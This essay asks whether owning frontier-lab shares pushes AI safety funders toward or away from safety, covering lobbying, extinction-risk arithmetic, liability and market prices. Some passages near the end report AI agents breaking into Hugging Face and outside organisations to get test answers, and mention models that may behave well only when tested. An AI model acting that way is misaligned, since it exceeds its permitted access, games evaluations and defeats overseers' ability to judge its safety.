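Export controls on advanced chips burden Anthropic's rivals much more clearly. They limit what Chinese labs can buy and reduce American chip makers' sales, but cost Anthropic almost nothing. Anthropic (2026) listed "smart export controls" among its policy priorities in February, and in July the company asked for tighter controls on chips and the equipment that makes them. It also wants action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Chinese labs publish many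 of the cheap open models that compete with Anthropic's, so a shareholder has good reason to like both policies.

It is harder to say whether the controls reduce danger. Anthropic argues that the democracies' lead is tenuous and that authoritarian governments would misuse the technology. A longer lead might also let American labs slow down without being overtaken. But they could use it to keep racing, and China may be less willing to join a pause with a country trying to hold it back. Transformer reported that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has criticised Anthropic's paper on competition with China for unfounded assumptions about how soon transformative AI will arrive and how quickly capabilities spread.

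Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether export controls reduce risk, but the controls burden rival labs in either case, so Anthropic's shareholders profit whoever is right. A funder with Anthropic shares should be more suspicious of their enthusiasm for export controls than of their support for audits in Illinois.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it. He wrote on X that the company was spreading fear to win regulation that favoured it, and that it was to blame for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups.

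Dario Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. Anthropic repeated the argument in February 2026, denying that it wanted to hold back smaller developers and saying that effective regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself.

Amodei's argument about start-ups is more convincing than Sacks's, because the thresholds in SB 53 and SB 315 protect the companies that Sacks said the laws would hurt. But Amodei's reply doesn't cover large or foreign rivals. More scrutiny can also add little work for a company that already publishes most of what the law requires.

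Anthropic has asked for stronger measures that would burden it more. In July it called for governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. This power would apply first to the most capable models, some of which Anthropic makes. A company that wanted only to burden its competitors would be unlikely to ask for this, though no government has yet granted the request.

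### Two political networks

Owners of different labs have also paid for opposing campaigns. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and some of OpenAI's investors funded the first large network, Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million.

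After the November 2026 elections, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gave these totals:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million in support |

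Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his congressional primary in June.

Leading the Future's success rate is higher partly because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Not all of its winners will act as it would like. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Its spending may still achieve more per dollar than Public First's, because blocking a law in Congress is easier than passing one.

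Anthropic itself gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network. The company barred the group from spending the money on election advertisements, as many people had expected it to do, a spokesperson confirmed in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The restriction matters less than it might seem, because a gift for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so about a quarter of its funds at that point came from Anthropic.

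### Interest or belief?

OpenAI's Brockman and Anthropic's Amodei funded opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. If financial interest alone decided which rules people supported, they should mostly agree, because both companies are far above the $500 million threshold and both have cheaper competitors that they might like to see regulated. A difference in belief explains the split better, especially since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety before they had any Anthropic shares to protect.

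The reaction inside OpenAI also fits. After the Bores race, Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future because so many of the company's employees objected. Many of those who objected presumably own OpenAI shares, and they were opposing a campaign for lighter regulation of their own employer.

Self-interest is better at explaining why both companies accepted the Illinois law, which burdens them very little. It may also explain some of Andreessen Horowitz's opposition, because the firm invests in start-ups, which are exempt now but hope to outgrow the exemption. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, endorsed the Illinois law only after it had passed, when opposing it could no longer achieve anything.

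### The lab's lobbying and a funder's grants

Anthropic lobbies with its own money, so its interests may well affect what it asks for. A safety funder supporting a policy group is supposed to be reducing danger from AI, whatever happens to the funder's shares. The two can support the same bill without either influencing the other. Three advocacy groups officially sponsored SB 53: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic was one supporter in a large coalition that also included labour groups.

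This overlap makes it hard to judge funders' motives from the bills they support. An Anthropic shareholder who pays for work on audits may be doing what any safety funder would do. A grant to a group that wants rules Anthropic opposes would be better evidence of the shareholder's motives, because they would lose money if the group succeeded.

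## Does the danger of a catastrophe give shareholders a reason to want safety?

An AI catastrophe could destroy a lab along with much else, so people who own shares in the lab might seem to have a special reason to prevent one. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A catastrophe would make the shares worthless.
2. The holder wants the shares to keep their value.
3. The holder can affect the risk of a catastrophe.
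4. So the holder has a reason to reduce that risk.

The danger of a catastrophe does give shareholders a reason to want safety, but a person with no shares may have the same reason, and other reasons may outweigh it. The argument shows that a stake pushes funders toward safety only if owning shares gives them a stronger reason than they would have with the same wealth in cash or government bonds. Shares don't strengthen the reason if the catastrophe kills everyone, but they do if it ruins the lab and leaves the shareholder alive, although the law lets shareholders escape most of the cost of a very large disaster.

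### Testing the premises

Extinction would make a lab's shares worthless, along with everything else a person could own. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that extinction would bring the return on both stocks and bonds to minus 100 percent. They contrast this with disasters that people survive, which can hurt stocks much more than bonds.

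A disaster that didn't kill everyone would probably ruin the lab that caused it, but its effect on other labs is harder to predict. If an OpenAI model caused the disaster, governments might shut down every frontier lab, including Anthropic, or customers might leave OpenAI for Anthropic. So an Anthropic shareholder has a clear financial reason to prevent disasters caused by Anthropic, but a less clear one to prevent disasters caused by anyone else.

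The second premise is true only while somebody can use the money. People want their shares to keep their value so they can spend or give away the proceeds, and after extinction they could do neither. A shareholder's main reason to prevent extinction is that they and everyone they care about would die, and they would have that reason even without the shares.

The third premise is true of the founders, who control Anthropic. Outside investors have few votes, but they can pay for safety work. Suppose $10 million in grants would lower the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that would preserve $150 million on average for all of Anthropic's shareholders. It would preserve about $1.6 million for Jaan Tallinn, whose shares are worth an estimated $15.6 billion. An investor in his position who cared only about the shares wouldn't make the grant,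 but would hope that other shareholders made it.

Competition weakens the third premise further. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the market is large enough, the companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A lab that drops out would still face the risk of accidents at rival labs, so its owners' wish to survive may not be enough to make it stop.

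### If everyone dies

Suppose a safety measure would lower the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent but cost the lab 5 percent of its value, perhaps by delaying a product. Without the measure, a shareholder has a 90 percent chance of keeping the whole stake, so its expected value is 90 percent of the stake's current value. With the measure, the shareholder has a 91 percent chance of keeping 95 percent of the stake's value, so the expected value falls to about 86.5 percent. A shareholder who counts only money would oppose the measure. Tallinn's expected loss from it would be about $550 million.

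The shareholder breaks even if the measure costs about 1.1 percent of the lab's value. The general rule is

break-even cost = fall in risk ÷ chance of survival with the measure

which here is 0.01 ÷ 0.91.

If the same person held the same wealth in cash, the measure would raise their expected wealth from 0.90 to 0.91 of the total, whatever it cost the lab. Cash gives its owner the same financial reason to survive as the shares do. The only motive the shares add here is one against any safety measure that costs the lab money.

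The break-even cost is still 1.1 percent even if the shares could be worth ten times as much when AI goes well. Shareholders would then have more to lose than people with cash, and so more to gain from a safety measure that costs the lab nothing. But 5 percent of a stake worth ten times as much is also ten times as much money.

Shareholders who think the danger is greater should accept higher costs to reduce it. If the risk of extinction is 50 percent, lowering it by one point is worth about 2 percent of the lab's value, and if the risk is 90 percent, it is worth about 9 percent. But the larger measures that safety campaigners want would often cost shareholders more than they are worth to them. The two-year joint halt in the earlier example cost shareholders about 17 percent of their stake. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent and counted only money would oppose that halt even if it removed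 the risk completely, because keeping 83 percent of the stake for certain is worth less than a 90 percent chance of keeping all of it.

### How much survival is worth to a rich person

Almost everyone values their life for more than the chance to keep their money. Most people also get less out of each extra dollar as they grow richer, which economists call the diminishing marginal utility of money. For both reasons, a shareholder should be willing to pay more for safety.

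The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in that year:

value of a year of life = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c)

Here c is yearly consumption, u(c) is the well-being it brings, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more dollar. If every dollar brought the same well-being, the answer would be 1, and a person would value a year of life at what they spent in it. Jones puts the value of a year of life for an average American at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so the answer is about 6.

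The multiple rises with wealth, at a rate that depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a risk aversion of 2, another common assumption, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

These assumptions give very different answers for the safety measure that lowers the risk from 10 to 9 percent. The table shows the largest loss of lab value that a purely selfish person would accept, if all their wealth were in the lab and their spending fell in proportion:

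| Shareholder | Every dollar counts equally | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $40,000 a year | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Spends $40 million a year | 1.1% | 13% | 99% |

Both an average American and the very rich shareholder would now support the measure that costs 5 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, the rich shareholder would give up nearly everything, because someone who spends $40 million a year can lose most of it and still live very well.

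Diminishing utility makes a rich shareholder less dangerous than the simple calculation suggests, because their shares become a weaker reason to oppose the measure. But it doesn't show that shares encourage safety. The rich shareholder wants to survive because they enjoy their life, and they would enjoy it just as much if the money were in bonds.

A stake that might multiply in value could still tempt its owner to gamble. Jones calculates how much risk a society should accept for the sake of AI-driven growth, and the answer depends heavily on its risk aversion. If AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, a society with logarithmic utility should use it for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of dying out. With a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. Even immediate and infinite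 wealth would justify a one-off risk of only about 7 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds extreme sensitivity to risk aversion, but concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety even if utility is logarithmic.

Longer lives are an exception. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable one-off risk with a risk aversion of 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra dollars do. A shareholder who hopes that AI will cure ageing might therefore accept a great deal of danger, but so might someone without shares who has the same hope.

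Money that a funder means to give away is different, because a large charity can find good uses for far more money than one person can enjoy. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity, and it may be roughly right to assume that every dollar of that part counts equally. But a funder who cares about the people the money would help should also care about them dying. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Five percent of Tallinn's stake is $780 million, which would save 156,000 people if a charity could save a life for every $5,000.

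So a conscientious funder who thought the measure worked would support it, even though it would leave less money to donate. But owning shares could make the funder quicker to doubt that the measure works.

### If the lab fails and its shareholders survive

Compared with cash, shares do add a motive for safety if the disaster would bankrupt the lab but leave the shareholder alive. Someone with cash would keep the money, so they have no direct financial reason to prevent the disaster, though it may harm them in other ways. A shareholder would lose the stake, so they would accept a cost of up to 1.1 percent of the lab's value to lower the risk from 10 to 9 percent.

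The motive is stronger for shareholders who have most of their wealth in the lab. One with 90 percent of their wealth there and logarithmic utility would accept a cost of about 2.8 percent, because a catastrophe would leave them only a tenth of their wealth to live on. The measure costs 5 percent, which is still more than they would accept. Smaller incidents, which damage customers' trust in a lab without bankrupting it, raise separate commercial questions.

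Limited liability weakens this motive in the largest disasters. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. If a lab worth $1.5 trillion does $5 trillion of harm, its owners bear at most 30 percent of the cost, and the victims, their insurers and governments bear the rest. The owners' loss would be the same if the harm were $50 trillion. They could bear less than 30 percent, since the victims would have to prove that the lab was responsible, and shareholders who sold before the disaster would lose nothing.

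Limited liability can also make a reckless decision profitable. Suppose the same lab could release a model that has a 90 percent chance of adding $200 billion to its value and a 10 percent chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster. If the lab releases the model, shareholders have a 90 percent chance of owning a company worth $1.7 trillion. Their shares then have an expected value of $1.53 trillion, which is $30 billion more than if the lab doesn't release it. The release also causes $350 billion in expected harm that the lab could never pay for.

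### The judgment proof problem

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they can't pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed how this affects safety. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to be careful, because it ignores the part it would never pay for. It also has too little reason to buy insurance, because the premium would cover harm that others would otherwise bear.

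Suppose a precaution costs the lab $20 billion and lowers the chance of the $5 trillion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $50 billion of harm on average, which is more than it costs. But the lab can lose only $1.5 trillion, so the precaution saves its shareholders just $15 billion on average, and they would rather not pay for it. Full insurance is an even worse deal for them, because without the precaution a fair premium would be $100 billion, while going uninsured would cost them $30 billion on average.

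The result depends on the kind of liability. The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would count the precaution as reasonable care, a lab that takes it owes nothing even if the disaster happens. A lab that skips it expects to lose $30 billion, so spending $20 billion on the precaution is cheaper. Shavell found that negligence rules can therefore produce adequate care from companies that couldn't pay for all the harm, provided they aren't too poor.

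But a negligence rule requires courts to know which precautions are reasonable, and experts on frontier AI often disagree about that. A lab might also lose its customers after a disaster even if a court cleared it, which would give shareholders some reason to want the lab to be careful under either rule.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around the problem. Courts would award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Suppose a model does $100 million of damage in an accident that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $5 trillion instead, and the lab could not have paid $3.5 trillion of that. The court would add a thousandth of the unpayable amount, or $3.5 billion, to what the lab owes. Weil also favours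 compulsory insurance and strict liability for some AI harms.

His proposal is unusual because it could make shareholders pay for the risk of extinction while people are still alive to sue the lab. But it works only if a smaller accident comes first. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. And the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but in this example they would be 35 times. The problem with compulsory insurance is that probably no insurer could pay out $5 trillion.

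A more drastic option is to abolish limited liability for harm to outsiders, as the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed for companies in general in 1991. Shareholders would pay the unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings. With about 1 percent of the lab, Tallinn would owe roughly $35 billion after the $5 trillion disaster, which is more than Forbes estimates he has. Very large disasters would leave even the richest shareholders unable to pay what they owed.

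Stronger liability would give owners more reason to want a careful lab, but it would also lower the value of their shares. A funder who owns shares therefore has a reason not to pay for campaigns for stronger liability. The fines in the state laws passed so far are too small to have much effect either way.

### Can market prices reflect the risk of extinction?

If Anthropic's share price fell whenever it did something dangerous, its shareholders would lose money at once, long before any disaster, and might object. This can in principle work for disasters that people survive, because investors who fear one can sell the shares and buy something safer, but nothing they could buy would be safer in an extinction.

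*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows formally that if two assets pay out on the same date, a chance of extinction before that date lowers both prices in the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Suppose a share and a bond both pay out in five years, and the share is worth two bonds. If investors come to believe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction by then, both prices fall by 10 percent, and the share is still worth two bonds. Endangering everyone therefore doesn't make a lab a worse investment than its more careful rivals.

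However, a risk of extinction reduces the value of later payments more. A 1 percent yearly risk takes 1 percent off the value of a payment due in a year and almost 10 percent off one due in ten years. Much of a frontier lab's value comes from distant profits, so fear of extinction should lower its share price relative to short-term bonds. But it would also lower the share price of any other company with equally distant profits, even one that has nothing to do with AI.

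Chow and colleagues argue that interest rates are a better place to look for this fear. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect to be much richer soon also save less. The simplest version of the theory is

real interest rate = impatience + growth ÷ σ

where the real interest rate is the rate after inflation and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. If impatience is 1 percent, growth is 1 percent and σ is 1, the interest rate is 2 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent. The risk of extinction counts as extra impatience, so a 10 percent yearly risk would add about 10 points.

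There is some evidence that people behave this way. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Another study found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. It is less clear that whole economies respond this way to a shared danger.

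In their original blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets badly underestimate how soon it will arrive. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing in March 2026 why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth.

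The economist Caleb Maresca offers another explanation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. According to Andrews and Farboodi, rates can fall in this kind of model because AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. The people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer, so they save more. Maresca's result concerns growth and not extinction, but if hopes of growth can push rates down while fear of extinction pushes them up, investors may fear extinction even when rates are low.

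Andrews and Farboodi also examined how American government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields, the interest rates on the bonds, fell around these releases and stayed lower for weeks. At some maturities, they fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

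Yields should have risen if faster progress had mainly made investors more afraid of extinction, but they fell. In the simplest model, the fall corresponds to a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds also changed relative to each other, which a change in extinction risk alone wouldn't cause. The releases had no clear effect on the American stock market as a whole or on shares in the chip maker Nvidia.

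The yield on ten-year American bonds reached 5 percent in September 2026. Fear of AI may explain part of that yield, but a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction would account for only about one percentage point of it.

Anthropic warned of existential risk in its listing documents, and its shares still rose 17 percent on their first day of trading. Many buyers probably didn't take the warning seriously. But even an investor who did would have gained little by holding cash instead, except the chance to spend it before a catastrophe.

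## Does a safer lab earn more?

Poor safety can cost a lab's shareholders money long before any catastrophe. If a model deletes a customer's files, the lab may lose the contract to a more careful rival. A funder who owns shares would then have a financial reason to want a safer lab. Safety seems to pay when customers can see the benefit and get it themselves. It pays much less when it slightly lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone, and most AI safety funders care mainly about such disasters.

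### The commercial case

Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). A company that lets a model write code or pay invoices unsupervised needs one that follows instructions.

Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Many of its customers can stop spending at any time, and its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

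A good reputation may also help a lab attract staff. Anthropic earns about $6.6 million a year per employee, by thezvi's count, so losing good people is expensive. OpenAI's directors tried to fire Sam Altman in 2023, apparently in part over safety, but he soon returned. The researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026).

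Accidents may also lead to regulation, but the threat of regulation gives each lab a weaker reason to be careful, because its rivals share the cost. Suppose there are three labs of equal size, and an accident at one of them leads to rules that cost the industry $300 billion. The careless lab pays $100 billion, and the two careful labs pay the rest.

### What customers will pay for

Suppose a business spends $10 million a year on a lab's models, and the models' mistakes cost it another $2 million. A model that made half as many mistakes would be worth up to $1 million a year more to the business. The business can test both models before choosing, so the lab with the more reliable model can charge more or win the contract.

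Now suppose a lab finds a way to remove a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would do $5 trillion of harm. Removing that risk is worth $500 million a year to the world, but only $500 a year to the same business if it would bear a millionth of the harm. The business can't check that the risk has fallen, and it would get the same protection if it bought from a rival, so the lab can charge almost nothing for the improvement.

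If the disaster would also ruin the lab, the lab's shareholders would gain something, but much less than $500 million a year, because they can't lose more than the lab is worth.

Most safety work falls somewhere between these examples:

| Safety work | Who benefits | Can customers check it? | Commercial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making fewer mistakes | The customer | Yes | High |
| Stopping outsiders from hijacking a model | The customer and its clients | Partly | Fairly high |
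| Refusing to help with weapons | Possible victims | Partly | Low, except after a scandal |
| Preventing a rare loss of control | Everyone | Hardly | Low |
| Publishing safety research | Everyone, including rivals | Yes | Mostly reputation |

Protection against misuse appears in two rows because customers care about only some of it. A bank will pay for a model that a fraudster can't trick into moving the bank's money, but it has little reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Refusals can also lose a lab sales. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by Boston 25 News, asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their safeguards as they compete with Chinese open models that answer more freely.

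Companies' reports to investors show a similar divide. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with 1,901 incidents in which AI systems caused harm. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67 percent of cases involving system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2 percent of cases involving harms to society, such as damage to public information or democracy.

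For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. A company may work to prevent harms it doesn't list, so the study measures what companies think investors care about, not how careful they are. Anthropic is an exception because it told investors about the risk of extinction.

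Methods that make today's models follow instructions may also help people control more dangerous models later, which would strengthen the commercial case for safety. But customers can reward only the behaviour they observe, and a model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged in its listing document that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

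Safety work that earns labs money is a poor target for grants. Labs will pay for reliability research anyway, so a donor who funds more of it may mostly save them money. Donations probably achieve more when they fund safety work that customers won't pay for. But a funder who owns shares in a lab has an incentive to favor the work customers notice, because that work is the most likely to raise the share price.

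### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic claimed in its listing document to have a culture "where frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing", The Straits Times reported. The company also warned there that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of the shares.

Safety might help the business overall even if some precautions cost more than they earn. But Anthropic's warning to investors includes the words "long-term". If safety always paid in the end, the company would only have needed to warn about the short and medium term. The warning shows that Anthropic hasn't promised that safety will pay, but it isn't a forecast, because lawyers write such warnings broadly to protect companies from lawsuits.

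Anthropic also called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear, according to Hindustan Times. In a sample week in July, it used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power on safety. Some safety research needs little computing, so that share doesn't prove neglect. But Anthropic would have no reason to call the returns unclear if an extra dollar spent on safety clearly earned as much as one spent on capability.

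Anthropic says it has given up some revenue, for example by choosing not to develop image and video generators. It considered them commercially attractive but wanted to use the computing for its research and safety priorities. I don't think this was much of a sacrifice, because it also left more computing for Anthropic's coding models, which bring in much of its revenue. A clearer case is its decision to limit access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it could have sold widely.

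### Who can choose safety that doesn't pay?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware. Mondaq's *From Algorithms To Altruism* explains that under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. But the board may still choose profit over purpose, as Dorff and Whitmer (2025) point out in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*.

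Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* notes that an ordinary company's directors can already choose safety whenever they can plausibly argue that it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them. The public benefit form therefore matters most for precautions that nobody could plausibly call profitable. It may also help a board refuse a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had rejected Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they distrusted him.

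The founders' special share gives them a majority of the vote on general matters, so other shareholders can't force them to put profit first. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to check the founders. Its five trustees elect three of the seven directors directly. The founders' votes decide another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must consent, and the founders will probably control that committee. Anthropic has used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

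Gadinis observes that the trust can't run the company from day to day. Trustees who disagree with the directors have to try to remove them, and may be unable to remove a majority. According to the Los Angeles Times column, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their devotion to safety.

So the founders have the power to accept a loss for the sake of safety. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders' voting power protects them from other shareholders' financial interests, but they still have their own, since each owns about $20 billion of shares.

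Fried and Reiter, who study corporate law at Harvard, worry about the opposite failure, in which people appointed to guard a mission harm both the investors and the mission. One of their examples is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its parent company, Unilever, had given an independent board power over the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then let the licensee keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's attempt to fire Altman as a similar failure, but two cases can't show how often this happens.

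Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. The shares sold above the expected price range, so if some investors did discount them, demand from others made up for it.

### The accidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while looking for answers to a test. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests, and the company cited the recent incidents in its listing document. If customers punished unsafe labs, OpenAI should have lost business that summer.

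There is little sign that safer labs earned more. thezvi writes that Anthropic struggled between July and September compared with OpenAI and others. He blames the quality of its models, which some customers disliked, and says OpenAI's Astra was impressive. On his account, customers cared more about which model worked best than about which lab had suffered the most alarming accident. But one quarter is a short time for large businesses to change supplier. Customers worried about accidents also had no obviously safer lab to go to, since Anthropic had caused some too.

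After the accidents, OpenAI paused training for a time and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up whatever the model would have earned that autumn. It also delayed its own stock market listing amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI chose to take these steps, and it would have lost less if it had been less cautious.

Anthropic's revenue from July to September was about $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Its valuation rose from $965 billion in its last private funding round to about $1.5 trillion at the listing price. The shares rose on their first day of trading, although the main American stock indices fell by more than 2 percent.

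A rising valuation shows that investors expected larger profits than before, after accounting for what they knew about the accidents. The accidents could still have cost shareholders money. Suppose Anthropic's value would have risen by 60 percent without them, to $1,544 billion. If they cost shareholders $44 billion, the valuation would still have risen by 55 percent. The rise also doesn't show that safety made Anthropic successful, since its models could have sold well for other reasons.

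An accident can also make a lab look more capable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited previously unknown software flaws, so the attack was evidence of skill as well as poor control. Investors respond to evidence of progress. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that in the days after leading labs released major models, the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive by 1.7 percent. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices shrank the gap to 0.9 percent and weakened the statistical support. This evidence comes from releases rather than accidents, but similar excitement could offset some of the damage when an accident reveals a new ability.

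Misbehaving models may also hurt a lab's earnings later. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that investors should ask how such models affect the labs' ability to grow. A business might tolerate an occasional accident from a model that drafts emails but refuse to let it run a factory.

### How share prices react to AI failures

Event studies are a better test than a change in valuation over several months. They compare a company's share price in the days around an event with the price expected from movements in the wider market, which removes much of the effect of general growth.

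Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that these failures lowered the companies' value. Smaller companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures hurt share prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order. This roughly fits the idea that investors mark companies down for problems customers notice, although safety came second.

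*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a far larger effect, an average loss of 21 percent. But it covers only five American companies, so one or two bad weeks unrelated to the incidents could account for much of the result. I wouldn't apply that figure to a frontier lab.

Share prices react less to an AI incident when the company has already disclosed the risk, according to research by Jiang and colleagues that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Anthropic gave investors about 80 pages of warnings. If the finding applies to frontier labs, those warnings may reduce how much a future accident hurts Anthropic's share price.

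Regulation could be a more important way for accidents to affect share prices. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to measure news about different AI risks, then checked whether shares that were sensitive to each kind of news earned higher returns. Only one kind had a reliable effect. Shen labels it misinformation, but it peaked mainly on news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. The shares most sensitive to this news earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for other risks.

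Shen infers that investors want extra return for holding shares that lose value when AI policy becomes uncertain. If so, an accident that makes policy less certain would lower share prices across the industry, including those of careful companies. Shen did not get a usable measure from news about failures of AI systems themselves. But the articles in the study end in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, and investors may have paid more attention to such failures since.

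### Would patient owners choose differently?

Safety often costs money now and saves it later, so an owner who plans to hold shares for decades might value safety more. Suppose a precaution costs a lab $1 billion today and saves it $3 billion in ten years. At a discount rate of 15 percent, the saving is worth $0.74 billion now, so the precaution loses money. At 5 percent, the saving is worth $1.84 billion, and the precaution is a good investment.

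Companies owned by charitable foundations offer some evidence on patient ownership. The economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues reported in 2018 that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. Part of the difference may arise because founders are unlikely to leave a failing business to a foundation. Longer survival also doesn't show that a company protects outsiders from harm.

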